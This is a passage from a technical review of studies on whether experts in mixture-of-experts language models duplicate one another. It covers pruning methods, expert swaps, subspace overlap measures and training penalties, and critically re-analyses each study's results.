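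*MoNE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) replaces each deleted expert with a constant vector, the expert's average output over the calibration tokens that the router sent to it. The router is unchanged and can still select a deleted expert. When it does, the layer adds the constant, multiplied by the usual gate value, and does not use another expert instead.

The average of an expert's output is the constant that approximates it with the smallest squared error, and that error equals the output's variance. MoNE therefore replaces experts whose outputs vary little. It multiplies the size of each expert's variation by the expert's average gate value when selected, and replaces the experts with the lowest products. Zhang and colleagues call the average gate value "frequency-based", but their formula divides by the number of times the expert runs, so it does not measure how often the expert is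 used.

An expert whose output vector is large but nearly the same for every input would get a high REAP score, even though MoNE could replace it almost perfectly with a constant vector. Such an expert is redundant without duplicating any other expert.

The table gives average scores over nine multiple-choice tests. Zhang and colleagues used 100 samples of general text for calibration and did not retrain the models.

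| Model | Original | 25% replaced | Largest share replaced with a loss of at most about one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 66.6 | 61.0 | 16% |
| Moonlight | 71.6 | 69.1 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 67.2 | 66.1 | 20% |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 71.9 | 71.8 | 25% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.8 | 72.7 | 24% |

These results weaken the case that models tolerate such cuts because their experts duplicate one another. In MoNE, a copy of a deleted expert cannot take over its tokens if the router had ranked the copy too low to select, yet both Qwen models lost about a point or less with a quarter of their experts removed. The tests may also fail to detect some of the damage. When MoNE was calibrated on general text, Qwen3-30B's score on MATH, a larger set of competition problems, fell from 50.5 to 9.4. A version trained to follow instructions kept its MATH score when Zhang and colleagues calibrated it on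 problems from the same set (46.9 before, 48.5 after).

Qwen2-57B was an exception. Its instruction-tuned version scored 69.9 on GSM8K before pruning, 64.9 after pruning calibrated on general text, and 52.9 after pruning calibrated on GSM8K. If its upcycled experts were interchangeable, calibrating on GSM8K should not have led to a lower score than calibrating on general text.

Retraining can also make it hard to tell whether a removed expert had a copy or other experts learned its work afterward. Zhang and colleagues removed a quarter of OLMoE's experts by router scores, then trained the model on another 2 billion tokens. Its average score rose from 50.1 to 64.1, close to the original 66.6. The remaining experts could have learned the lost features during this training, so the recovery doesn't show that they already had them.

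### Choosing the surviving experts as a set

A method that evaluates experts together can remove one of two copies and keep the other. *Not All Experts Are Equal* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version, which tries every possible set of experts to keep in a layer and chooses the set whose output is closest to the original layer's. This needs no separate measure of similarity, because deleting one copy changes the output little if the other processes its tokens instead, while deleting both changes it a lot.

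There are only 70 ways to keep four of Mixtral's eight experts in a layer, but about 1.8 billion billion ways to keep 32 of 64. Zhang and colleagues point out that exhaustive search is impossible for models with 64 experts per layer.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by choosing one survivor at a time. Their first method, Projection Energy Expert Pruning (PEEP), uses each expert's average output $\mu_i$. It looks for a set $S$ of experts that minimises

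$$\sum_i w_i\,\lVert\mu_i-P_S\,\mu_i\rVert^2,$$

where $P_S\,\mu_i$ is the closest match to $\mu_i$ that any weighted combination of the survivors' averages can give. At each step, PEEP subtracts from each remaining candidate the part that the current survivors already cover. It then adds the candidate whose leftover direction accounts for most of the experts' average outputs. The weight $w_i$ is normally how often the router selects the expert.

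Distributional Coverage Expert Pruning (DCEP) instead tries to keep a close match for every expert:

$$\min_S\ \sum_i w_i\,\min_{j\in S}d_{ij}.$$

The distance $d_{ij}$ compares the averages and standard deviations of the two experts' outputs. If $S$ already contains one of two copies, adding the other brings no improvement, so DCEP would tend to keep one of each pair.

Neither method compares outputs token by token. PEEP also treats an expert as fully covered if its average output is the exact negative of a remaining expert's, because multiplying by −1 gives a perfect match. The router cannot use negative gate values, so the remaining expert could not replace the deleted one.

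The next table separates the effect of similarity from that of importance. Scores are averages over six tests for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and eight for Qwen3-30B. "Without weights" means every expert has the same $w_i$.

| Method | DeepSeek, 75% kept | DeepSeek, 50% kept | Qwen3, 75% kept | Qwen3, 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.4 | 19.0 | 58.7 | 29.6 |
| Frequency only | 38.4 | 24.2 | 72.4 | 41.2 |
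| REAP | 41.3 | 27.5 | 73.2 | 56.6 |
| PEEP without weights | 43.6 | 29.8 | 70.0 | 46.1 |
| DCEP without weights | 42.6 | 29.4 | 70.0 | 51.0 |
| PEEP with frequency | 42.9 | 30.5 | 75.0 | 57.1 |
| DCEP with frequency | 43.1 | 29.4 | 74.0 | 58.8 |

The original models averaged 49.0 and 78.6. Even without frequency weights, PEEP and DCEP did far better than random choice, so average outputs are useful for choosing which experts to keep. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they beat REAP by one to two points, which is the best evidence here that covering different outputs helps. On Qwen3, they scored 3 points lower than REAP with 75% of the experts kept and 6 to 10 points lower with 50%. They beat it there only with frequency weights, by 0.5 to 2.2 points.

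Most of the advantage over REAP comes from mathematics. On the four general tests, the better of the two methods beat REAP by 0.2 to 0.8 points. On mathematics, with half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts kept, PEEP scored 14.8 and REAP 7.1, but deleting experts by frequency alone scored 13.3. So most of PEEP's lead there could come from its frequency weights rather than from avoiding similar experts. With 75% of Qwen3's experts kept, 2.5 points of PEEP's 3.5-point lead in mathematics come from AIME 2024, where PEEP solved 23 of 30 problems and REAP solved 20.

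Differences of this size can also come from how a method spreads its deletions across layers. *EvoESAP* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) kept each layer's order of expert removal fixed and varied only how many experts each layer lost. It searched for the allocation whose next-token predictions overlapped most with the original model's. With half the experts removed from ERNIE-4.5-21B, this raised the MATH-500 score by 19.6% over equal cuts in every layer, without any new information about which experts resemble one another. But uneven cuts based on how often experts run made OLMoE worse than equal cuts did.

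With half of Qwen3's experts removed, DCEP reached 58.8, compared with 78.6 for the original model. If nearly every expert had a close copy, a method that reliably kept one of each pair should have come close to the original. The gap doesn't prove that there are no close copies, because DCEP's distance measure could have missed copies that respond to rare tokens or differ by a constant. But its two-point lead over a pruning score that ignores similarity is too small to be evidence that such copies are common.

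## Exchanging experts and changing routes

Deleting an expert also makes the router pick a substitute and may rescale the other gate values. In a swap, a researcher instead replaces expert A with expert B, keeps the token, its hidden state and the other selected experts fixed, and measures the change in the layer's output or the next-token loss.

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) points out that two routes (sets of selected experts) of the same size can give different losses for the same token, but the model learns only from the route that ran. Training therefore doesn't show whether an unselected expert would have done equally well, and finding out requires running the token through that expert.

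### What a swap has to beat

If B takes over A's gate value $g$, the squared error relative to the layer's weighted sum is

$$\frac{g^2\,\lVert E_B(x)-E_A(x)\rVert^2}{\big\lVert\sum_i g_i(x)E_i(x)\big\rVert^2}.$$

This error can be tiny simply because $g$ is small. A fair test therefore also measures the error from removing A's output without replacing it, which is $g^2\lVert E_A(x)\rVert^2$ before dividing. If the outputs of A and B are equally long, substituting B gives a smaller error than removing A only when their cosine is above 0.5, and gives twice the error when the outputs are unrelated (cosine 0).

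### Swapping one expert at a time

Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *HDA-MoE*, swapped experts in Mixtral, a DeepSeek model and two Qwen models. They wanted to let a chip send tokens to less busy experts. For each token, they replaced one selected expert with one that had just missed selection, using the new expert's own, lower gate value, and compared the layer's weighted sum before and after. When the replaced expert was not the highest-scoring one, the cosine similarity between the two sums averaged 0.949, and they concluded that lower-ranked experts are "highly substitutable". Replacing the top expert changed the output more.

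Unrelated experts could produce the same figure. Suppose the replaced expert's output contributes 5% of the sum's squared length, and the replacement's output is equally long but at right angles to everything else. The cosine between the original and new sums is then 0.95. Leaving the slot empty would give 0.975, so a high score may only mean that the replaced expert contributed little. Huang and colleagues found that a few of the selected experts have most of the gate weight.

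They also let their method reroute tokens throughout the model. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 11%, 28% or 56%, depending on the hardware they assumed, though a separate check of their final settings found a rise of only 4%. In the worst case, the most likely next token changed 27% of the time. Yet judged by benchmark accuracy alone, these experts would seem interchangeable. Accuracy was 74.7% instead of 74.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 90.3% instead of 90.0% on a set of science questions.

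Jiao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Parameter Utilization by Sharing Neural Experts Across Layers in Transformers*, exchanged experts between layers. Their model had 36 layers with four experts each, and the router selected one per token, so a replacement had to process its tokens without help from other experts in the layer. For each expert in layers 24 to 32, they found the expert in layers 1 to 8 with the highest CKA to it and copied that expert's weights into the deeper layer. They also tried the reverse direction and random exchanges. The table gives the increase in perplexity on 50,000 tokens, without retraining.

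| Exchange | 5% of experts replaced | 20% of experts replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow expert into deep layer, matched by CKA | 1.22 | 3.45 |
| Deep expert into shallow layer, matched by CKA | 1.54 | 3.98 |
| Random, between shallow and deep layers | 4.20 | 12.80 |
| Random, between any layers | 4.15 | 15.30 |

The matched exchanges did far less damage than the random ones, so CKA carries some information about which expert is the better substitute. Jiao and colleagues make the stronger claim that experts are "largely interchangeable across depths". But if the model's perplexity was originally around 10, as in other models of this size that they trained, an increase of 3.45 adds 0.30 nats to the loss, which is a large drop in quality. Random exchange is also an easy baseline to beat, since a random expert can be worse than none, and they do not report what happens when the same experts output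 nothing.

### Do selected experts cover different parts of the input?

If the experts selected for a token divide the work, each might handle a different part of its hidden state. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, tested a geometric version of this idea. For each expert, they collected the hidden states of tokens that the router sent to it and found the 128 directions in which these states vary most. These directions span the expert's input subspace. The distance between two such subspaces is

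$$d(U,V)=\Big(\frac1{128}\sum_{i=1}^{128}\sin^2\theta_i\Big)^{1/2},$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles, found by pairing up the closest directions of the two subspaces. The distance is 0 for identical subspaces and 1 if every direction of one is at right angles to the other.

Since a raw distance is hard to interpret, Tian and colleagues compare it with variation inside each expert's own region. They pick many of the expert's tokens, take the 256 nearest hidden states around each one, and fit a local subspace to them. Their Expert Subspace Separation Index (ESSI) is

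$$\mathrm{ESSI}=\frac{\text{average distance between two experts' subspaces}}{\text{average distance between an expert's subspace and its local subspaces}}.$$

The denominator gives more weight to busier experts. Over 18 layers of six models, the index ranged from 0.776 to 1.060, with a median of 0.969. Two experts' subspaces therefore differ about as much as one expert's subspace differs between small neighbourhoods. Tian and colleagues take this as evidence against a strict division of directions between experts, which they say would put the index well above 1.

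The index could not have gone far above 1, however. The distance in the numerator cannot exceed 1, and the denominator was between 0.715 and 0.894, so the index would have been only 1.12 to 1.40 even if all experts had subspaces at right angles to one another. Part of the denominator is probably noise, because 256 points are few for estimating 128 directions.

One minus the squared distance is the average squared cosine between matched directions, which measures how much two subspaces overlap. Two random subspaces of this size would overlap by 6% in a model of width 2,048 and by 3% in Mixtral. The table gives the range over three layers of each model, and its last column covers whole routes.

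| Model | ESSI | Highest possible ESSI | Approximate overlap | Residual of another route ÷ residual of actual route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.78–0.86 | 1.12–1.17 | 46–53% | 1.08–1.09 |
| OLMoE | 0.94–0.98 | 1.14–1.20 | 30–34% | 1.31–1.43 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 0.95–1.01 | 1.21–1.27 | 36–39% | 1.76–1.90 |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.86–1.02 | 1.25–1.40 | 33–59% | 1.01–1.22 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.02–1.03 | 1.19–1.25 | 27–32% | 1.21–1.30 |
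| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.05–1.06 | 1.21–1.27 | 23–31% | 1.23–1.33 |

The experts do overlap, most of all in Mixtral and in two layers of Gemma4. For the last column, Tian and colleagues combined the subspaces of all the experts selected for a token and measured the residual, the share of the hidden state that lies outside the combined subspace. They did the same for another set of experts that were used equally often. The selected experts left a smaller residual in all 18 layers, so the experts are not interchangeable in this respect.

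However, these figures, like the routing measures, describe the tokens that experts receive, not what the experts compute. Two experts with the same input subspace may detect entirely different features within it.

### Crossing the expert with its predecessors

A selected expert might be a good match for the token by itself, or it might be especially useful next to the other experts on the route. Tian and colleagues separate these possibilities with a two-by-two design. They rank the selected experts by router score, although in the model all of them run at the same time. For a set $P$ of experts, $\rho(P)$ is the share of the hidden state outside their combined subspaces. The novelty of a further expert $c$ is the fraction of this remainder that it covers:

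$$q(c\mid P)=\frac{\rho(P)-\rho(P\cup\{c\})}{\rho(P)}.$$

If the first expert leaves 50% of the hidden state uncovered and the second reduces this to 40%, the second has a novelty of 0.2. The design compares the selected expert with the highest-scoring expert that the router did not select. It evaluates both after the experts that actually precede the selected one, and again after the same number of other experts.

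The table shows the calculation for an expert in second place. The four novelty values are invented, but they give advantages close to those measured in layer 4 of OLMoE.

| | After the actual first expert | After other first experts |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the selected expert | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Novelty of the rival | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Advantage of the selected expert | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The interaction is the first advantage minus the second, or −0.09 here. A positive interaction would mean that the selected expert's advantage is larger with its actual predecessors, as expected if the router chose experts that complement one another.

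Tian and colleagues ran this test for 39 combinations of layer and rank: 21 in OLMoE, 3 in Mixtral and 15 in DeepSeekMoE. The selected expert had a higher average novelty than its rival in all 39. The interaction was also negative in all 39, which means that the selected expert's actual predecessors reduced its lead. The interaction ranged from −0.102 to −0.010, and every 95% confidence interval lay below zero.

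This result is likely because two experts that often run together receive many of the same tokens, so their subspaces cover many of the same directions. If two experts always run together with equal gate values, their subspaces are identical, and the second adds no novelty even if the two compute completely different things. A negative interaction can therefore occur between experts that duplicate each other or between experts that do different work on the same tokens.

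Much of the interaction's size also reflects how small a remainder the actual predecessors leave. When Tian and colleagues used only alternatives that left a very similar remainder, the interaction in the OLMoE example shrank from −0.097 to −0.012. This strict matching kept only about 8% of the cases in OLMoE and Mixtral, but the estimates were still negative in all 24 of those models' combinations.

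They acknowledge that the method covers only inputs and captures only linear structure, in just 128 directions per expert. They therefore used the next-token loss to test whether overlapping experts still contribute.

### What each further expert adds to prediction

Tian and colleagues added the selected experts one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring one, and recorded how much the loss fell. They kept the route fixed, so no other expert could replace those not yet added. The loss fell clearly in 24 of the 39 additions, and in the other 15 the confidence interval included zero.

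| Model and layer | Loss reduction from the second expert, nats | Loss reduction from the last expert, nats | Additions with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 4 | 0.0088 | −0.0008 | 4 of 7 |
| OLMoE, layer 8 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 6 of 7 |
| OLMoE, layer 16 | 0.0906 | 0.0030 | 7 of 7 |
| Mixtral, layers 8, 16 and 32 | 0.0023–0.0050 | (second is last) | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeekMoE, layer 7 | 0.0011 | 0.0004 | 0 of 5 |
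| DeepSeekMoE, layer 14 | 0.0050 | −0.00004 | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeekMoE, layer 28 | 0.0189 | 0.0001 | 2 of 5 |

A result can be inconclusive because the test is imprecise or because the effect is close to zero. In layer 7 of DeepSeekMoE, the second expert could have lowered the loss by as much as 0.0068 nats or raised it by as much as 0.0041, so the test was too imprecise to settle much. In layer 28, the interval for the sixth expert ends at 0.0008 nats, so that expert hardly affects the average prediction. DeepSeekMoE's two shared experts ran throughout and may have done part of the work.

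The gains are good evidence that later experts are useful even when their inputs overlap with those of earlier ones, but weaker evidence that these experts compute something different. Suppose the first two experts are exact copies with gate values of 0.3 and 0.2. Adding the second only changes the multiplier on their shared output from 0.3 to 0.5, yet the loss may well fall because later layers were trained with the larger output. One could test for this by leaving out the second expert and adding its gate value to the first's. If that lowered the loss as much as adding the second expert did, the second might be a copy.

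Tian and colleagues also compared replacing the first expert with replacing all the later ones together. Replacing the first had the larger effect in seven of nine layers. In the other two, layers 8 and 16 of OLMoE, replacing the later seven experts had the larger effect, by 0.013 and 0.085 nats.

Finally, they trained small six-layer models with either four experts, one selected per token, or eight experts of half the width, two selected per token. The two designs had nearly equal numbers of parameters and used nearly equal computation. The eight-expert design reached a loss of 5.12, compared with 5.23 for the four-expert design, and the gap was similar in each of three runs. Because the number and width of the experts changed together, the gap could come from the larger number of possible expert combinations, so it is weak evidence of how similar the experts are.

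### Different experts, similar sums

In *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) exchanged parts of a route rather than single experts. They studied merged models, which combine the weights of several specialised versions of one MoE model. Expert 1 is combined with expert 1 and expert 2 with expert 2, so each layer keeps all its experts, unlike when experts within a layer are merged. After merging, 26% to 54% of the expert sets chosen by the router differed from those in the specialised source model, depending on the model and the merging method.

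For one token per prompt, Wang and colleagues computed the layer's weighted sum twice from the merged model's hidden state and experts, once with the merged model's route and gate values and once with the source model's. In the 727 cases where the two routes had different experts, they also compared each expert found only in the merged model's route with each one found only in the source model's.

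The closest pair of entering and leaving experts had a mean cosine of only 0.041 to 0.096, depending on the setting. The two weighted sums had mean cosines of 0.896 to 0.976, and they were more similar than the closest pair in all 727 cases.

At a cosine below 0.1, an entering expert with the same gate value and output length as the leaving one would on average be a worse substitute for it than an empty slot. These experts are not duplicates. Wang and colleagues conclude that the redundancy is in the mixture, because different selections of experts can produce sums that point in nearly the same direction.

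But most of the agreement comes from experts that belong to both routes. Wang and colleagues therefore compared each source route with 32 random routes that kept these shared experts and the same set of gate values, but filled the remaining places with randomly chosen experts.

| Model and merging method | Closest exchanged pair | Source route | Random routes | Random ÷ source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
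| DeepSeekMoE, plain average | 0.050 | 0.902 | 0.769 | 85% |
| DeepSeekMoE, task arithmetic | 0.043 | 0.895 | 0.748 | 84% |
| OLMoE, plain average | 0.074 | 0.976 | 0.855 | 88% |
| OLMoE, task arithmetic | 0.084 | 0.966 | 0.854 | 88% |
| Qwen3, plain average | 0.041 | 0.953 | 0.840 | 88% |
| Qwen3, task arithmetic | 0.096 | 0.957 | 0.841 | 88% |

Task arithmetic adds each specialist's changes to a common base model. The source-route figures come from the run with random controls, and for DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE they differ slightly from the main run's figures.

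The cosine with random routes is thus 84% to 88% of the observed cosine, and the source routes raise it by only 0.112 to 0.147. Even this difference may not come from the exchanged experts. The random routes use the source route's gate values, but the method's description suggests that these values are assigned to experts at random, so an expert with a large gate value in the merged model may get a small one.

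Suppose a route has four experts with gate values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their outputs have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If an unrelated expert replaces the last one, the cosine between the route's old and new combined outputs is 0.97. If the four gate values are also shuffled among the three remaining experts and the new one, the average cosine drops to 0.75. The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 is larger than any that Wang and colleagues observed, although the exchanged experts have nothing in common.

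The experts common to both routes could explain all of the observed similarity if the exchanged experts account for only about 3% to 11% of the sum's squared length. Even unrelated replacements would then produce cosines this high. Such a small share is plausible when a route has six or eight experts and changes mainly among the lowest-scoring ones. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced only the lowest-scoring selected expert, and the cosine was 0.951 to 0.990.

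### When a combination is replaceable and its members are not

Real redundancy between mixtures is possible all the same. Let $m$, $p$ and $q$ be vectors at right angles to one another, with $m$ of length 1 and the other two of length 3. Four experts have these outputs for a token:

$$E_A=m+p,\qquad E_B=m-p,\qquad E_C=m+q,\qquad E_D=m-q.$$

With equal gate values, A and B add up to $2m$, and so do C and D, so either pair can replace the other exactly. But each expert in one pair has a cosine of only 0.1 with each expert in the other. Replacing only A with C gives $2m+q-p$, which has a cosine of 0.43 with the original sum and is more than twice as long.

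In this example, the layer can produce $m$ in two ways, but comparing individual experts would reveal little of this redundancy. Removing one expert would do great harm, although the token could be rerouted from one pair to the other without any. The redundancy would also depend on the router selecting the right pairs with the right gate values.

One could test whether trained models contain such combinations by subtracting the contribution of the shared experts from both sums and comparing the remainders. If the remainders still had a high cosine similarity but the individual experts did not, the redundancy would lie in the combination. The cosine similarity between the whole sums cannot distinguish this case from a few weak experts being swapped.

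### Why a similar direction can still change the prediction

Even a cosine of 0.9 leaves a squared error of at least 19%, and that error may lie in a direction that later layers depend on. Wang and colleagues tested the effect on prediction by restoring the source route for one token in one layer of the merged model. Across 80 cases per setting, this raised the next-token loss by an average of 0.03 nats in DeepSeekMoE and by 0.11 and 0.16 nats in OLMoE. The loss rose more in OLMoE even though its cosines were higher, but the samples were small and the intervals wide.

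Restoring the source routes for whole test questions had no clear effect on accuracy. For DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE, the changes ranged from −2.7 to +3.1 percentage points on sets of 256 questions, and all twelve confidence intervals included zero. Some intervals extended beyond five points in one direction, so a moderate effect remains possible.

A token-by-token comparison of nearby routes supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues compared the merged model's route with eight or nine alternatives on average, most of them small variations. The model's route had the lowest loss, or tied for it, in 10% to 13% of cases, about as often as a route picked at random from the list would. The nearby routes were therefore about as good on average as the chosen one. They still gave different losses for individual tokens, so their similar average performance does not show that their experts are functionally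 identical.

*Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tests exchanging the router instead of the experts. It compares a model trained with eight selected experts with one trained with a varying number. When both used eight, their sets differed by only 0.57 experts on average, though the top expert differed for 13.6% of tokens. Yet replacing only the router did not give the full benefit, which required training the router and experts together. Experts adapt to the tokens they receive, so even a small change in routing can send them tokens they handle less well.

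The damage measured on a benchmark depends on how many layers change. Wang and colleagues shuffled the router's scores among the experts in merged OLMoE models, so tokens went to essentially arbitrary experts. Normal accuracy on 256 science questions was 50.8%.

| Layers with shuffled router scores | Accuracy in four runs |
|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 48.8–53.1% |
| 4 of 16 | 36.3–38.3% |
| 16 of 16 | 18.0–24.6% |

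With one layer shuffled, accuracy rose in two runs and fell in two. The same routing errors in four layers lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 points. Duplicate experts would explain the one-layer result, but a single layer may also contribute too little for the damage to be detectable with 256 questions. An unchanged score after an exchange in one layer is therefore weak evidence that the experts there are interchangeable.

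## Training experiments that change how similar experts become

Researchers can also change training so that experts become more or less alike, then check whether the model improves. Such an experiment can show whether similarity affects the model's performance, but only if the intervention changes little besides similarity.

### Penalising similar weights

Kim (2026), in *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, added a penalty to the training loss for experts whose up matrices are not orthogonal:

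$$\lambda\sum_{i<j}\cos(W_i,W_j)^2.$$

The cosine is the flattened score, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Kim trained small models of about 130 million parameters, with eight experts per layer and two selected per token, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The table gives the mean squared cosine between the experts' up matrices and between the outputs of the two selected experts, for five of the seven values of $\lambda$.

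| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Overlap of weights | Overlap of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00054 | 0.572 |
| 0.001 | 0.00075 | 0.581 |
| 0.01 | 0.00116 | 0.577 |
| 0.1 | 0.00204 | 0.593 |
| 0.2 | 0.00278 | 0.564 |

The penalty increased the overlap it was meant to reduce, which is strange because its gradient pushes the overlap down. Kim suggests that the penalty interferes with the natural course of training, but an error in the training code could also explain the increase. Either way, the experiment does not show what happens when experts' weights become more orthogonal.

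It does show that the weight overlap can grow fivefold while the output overlap stays about the same. Across the seven strengths, the correlation between weight overlap and output overlap was −0.293 (p = 0.523). Kim concludes that weight and output geometry are independent, but seven points are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.857 to 0.590, and only a correlation beyond about ±0.75 would have been significant. The weight overlap also changed little in absolute terms. The typical cosine between weights rose from 0.02 to 0.05, far below the 0.2 to 0.4 found in Mixtral.

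The penalty affected prediction inconsistently. Kim compared models without it and with $\lambda=0.001$ on three datasets, including Penn Treebank, a small collection of mostly news text.

| Dataset | Runs | Perplexity without penalty | Perplexity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 3 | 3.76 ± 0.02 | 3.73 ± 0.05 |
| TinyStories | 5 | 5.94 ± 0.08 | 6.00 ± 0.32 |
| Penn Treebank | 3 | 6.17 ± 0.95 | 5.74 ± 1.11 |

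All three differences are within the spread between runs. The penalty was also tiny at this strength. For 28 pairs of experts overlapping as much as they did in the unpenalised model, it added about 0.000015 per layer to the loss, while the prediction loss on TinyStories was about 1.8.

Even a penalty that worked might not reduce duplication, because shuffled copies already have a flattened score close to zero.

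### How orthogonal weights can produce similar outputs

Kim's explanation for the gap between weights and outputs starts from what orthogonality means for whole matrices. The cosine of $W_1$ and $W_2$ is zero when the diagonal entries of $W_1^\top W_2$ add up to zero. For a hidden state $x$, the dot product of the two results is

$$(W_1x)\cdot(W_2x)=x^\top W_1^\top W_2\,x,$$

which can be large for a particular $x$ even if that sum is zero. For example, take

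$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

These matrices are orthogonal. Both turn the input (1, 0) into (1, 0), but one turns (0, 1) into (0, 1) and the other turns it into (0, −1). If real hidden states lie mostly along the first axis, the two matrices give nearly the same outputs.

Kim's output score squares the cosine, so it gives both inputs in the example the maximum overlap of 1. An average of 0.57 could therefore come from outputs that agree, outputs that oppose each other, or a mixture of the two. A constant that every expert adds to its output would also raise the average. The penalty covered only the up matrices, so the gate and down matrices could still resemble one another.

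Kim trained without a load-balancing penalty, so the router may have sent most tokens to the same two experts. If it did, the output score would mostly reflect that pair, while the weight score averages over all 28 pairs.

### Penalising similar outputs

Do, Le and Tran (2025) penalize similar outputs directly in *SimSMoE*. Their method counts the tokens each pair of experts shares, because they found that pairs that shared more tokens had more similar outputs. At intervals during training, it measures the CKA of pairs that share many tokens. If the score exceeds a threshold, typically between 0.3 and 0.7, the method adds it to the training loss.

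The results were slightly better than with ordinary training. Perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 37.39 to 37.30 in a model with 28 million parameters, from 33.23 to 32.51 with 63 million, and from 32.75 to 31.77 with 135 million. Do and colleagues also trained a model with 1.03 billion parameters and 64 experts per layer to predict single characters, running each setting three times. The loss fell from 1.10 to 1.08 bits per character with two experts selected, and from 1.10 to 1.09 with eight.

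These gains are hard to attribute to less similar experts. CKA is insensitive to rotation, so training could remove real disagreement between outputs or leave real agreement in place without much change in the score. The method also passes the outputs through a small extra network before computing CKA. Training adjusts this network too, so the network could lower the score by discarding what the two outputs have in common, even if the experts don't change. Do and colleagues show a heatmap of the difference between two experts' representations with and without their method, but don't report how far similarity fell across the model.

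### Separating the tokens that experts receive

*Function Over Form*, by He and colleagues, changes the routing instead. Each expert gets a signature, a list with a 1 for every token in the batch that the router sends to it and a 0 for every other token. The distance between two signatures is the number of tokens on which they differ:

$$d_{ij}=n_i+n_j-2c_{ij},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ receives and $c_{ij}$ is the number that both receive. If two experts each receive 100 tokens and share 30, their distance is 140.

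Because the router always selects the same number of experts, the distances between all pairs of experts add up to a fixed total. The method, DO-loss, penalises the sum of the squared distances, which is lowest when all pairs are equally far apart. Every expert then receives the same number of tokens, and every pair has the same number of tokens in common.

He and colleagues describe this as the smallest possible overlap. But when experts have equal loads, it is also the average overlap under any routing that selects the same number of experts. DO-loss therefore reduces the overlap between pairs that share unusually many tokens, without changing the average. A router that chose experts at random would come close to the optimum, so a low DO-loss does not guarantee specialised experts.

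They trained models on 100 billion tokens. Each model has 4.8 billion parameters, of which 0.5 billion are active per token, and each layer has 128 experts, of which eight are selected per token. The next table compares DO-loss with three alternatives. Loss-free balancing adds a bias to each expert's router score and adjusts that bias until the load is even. Global balancing is the usual load-balancing penalty, computed over the whole training batch. The third penalises the cosines between router vectors.

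| Training method | CKA, layer 4 | CKA, layer 8 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-free balancing | 0.263 | 0.115 | 8.4620 |
| Global balancing penalty | 0.089 | 0.077 | 8.4604 |
| Orthogonal router vectors | 0.084 | 0.084 | 8.4664 |
| DO-loss over the whole batch | 0.086 | 0.071 | 8.4433 |

He and colleagues computed CKA on the experts' neuron activations rather than their final outputs. This suits a search for duplicated features because it compares what the experts detect, regardless of neuron order. They took the square root of the usual score, so 0.263 corresponds to an ordinary CKA of 0.07. All the scores are low, and the score expected by chance depends on the number of test tokens, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the values themselves.

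In the table, methods with lower similarity scores do not consistently have lower perplexity. Orthogonal router vectors cut the layer-4 similarity score by two thirds compared with loss-free balancing, but gave the worst perplexity of the four methods. He and colleagues attribute the high perplexity to a very uneven load that left some experts with few tokens. DO-loss had almost the same layer-4 score as the global balancing penalty but a lower perplexity.

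All four perplexities are within 0.3% of one another. DO-loss had the best score on all six benchmarks, for example 14.6% on GSM8K compared with 13.2% for global balancing. It also did better in a model with 30 billion parameters, with a perplexity of 6.086 compared with 6.099. In a smaller model, it did slightly worse than loss-free balancing when there were 32 experts, but better when there were 64 or 128.

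The same paper also introduces replica experts, which are deliberate duplicates. During training, the system copies heavily used experts to less busy chips and divides their tokens between the copies. It sends the copies' gradients back to the original expert and overwrites the copies with the updated weights. Each copy therefore remains identical to its original, and the model learns the same thing as it would without copies. The copying evens out the work across chips but does not affect how similar the learned experts become.

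### A router with orthogonal vectors

Omi and colleagues replaced the usual balancing penalty with one that makes the router's vectors orthogonal and gives each a length of about 1. If the columns of $R$ are the router vectors, the penalty is

$$\lVert R^\top R-I\rVert_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences between $R^\top R$ and the identity matrix. They call the method SimBal. The aim is for similar tokens to get similar router scores, so that they go to the same experts throughout training.

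They argue that an orthogonal router preserves the angles between tokens, but this holds only within the directions that the router vectors span. Their large model has 32 router vectors in a space of 1,536 dimensions, so differences between tokens along the other 1,504 dimensions do not affect the scores.

To measure redundancy, Omi and colleagues run every expert on about 4 million tokens, compute the cosine between the outputs of each pair, and average over pairs and tokens:

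$$\mathrm{PES}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(E_i(x),E_j(x)\big)\Big].$$

The paper calculates pairwise expert similarity (PES) for each layer and reports the lowest layer, to avoid occasional spikes in single layers. The medium model has 627 million parameters and the large one 3.14 billion, and both select 4 of 32 experts.

| Model and training method | Lowest PES | Perplexity |
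|---|---|---|
| Medium, balancing penalty | 0.0255 | 14.086 |
| Medium, SimBal | 0.0044 | 13.685 |
| Large, balancing penalty | 0.0241 | 8.517 |
| Large, SimBal | 0.0028 | 8.304 |

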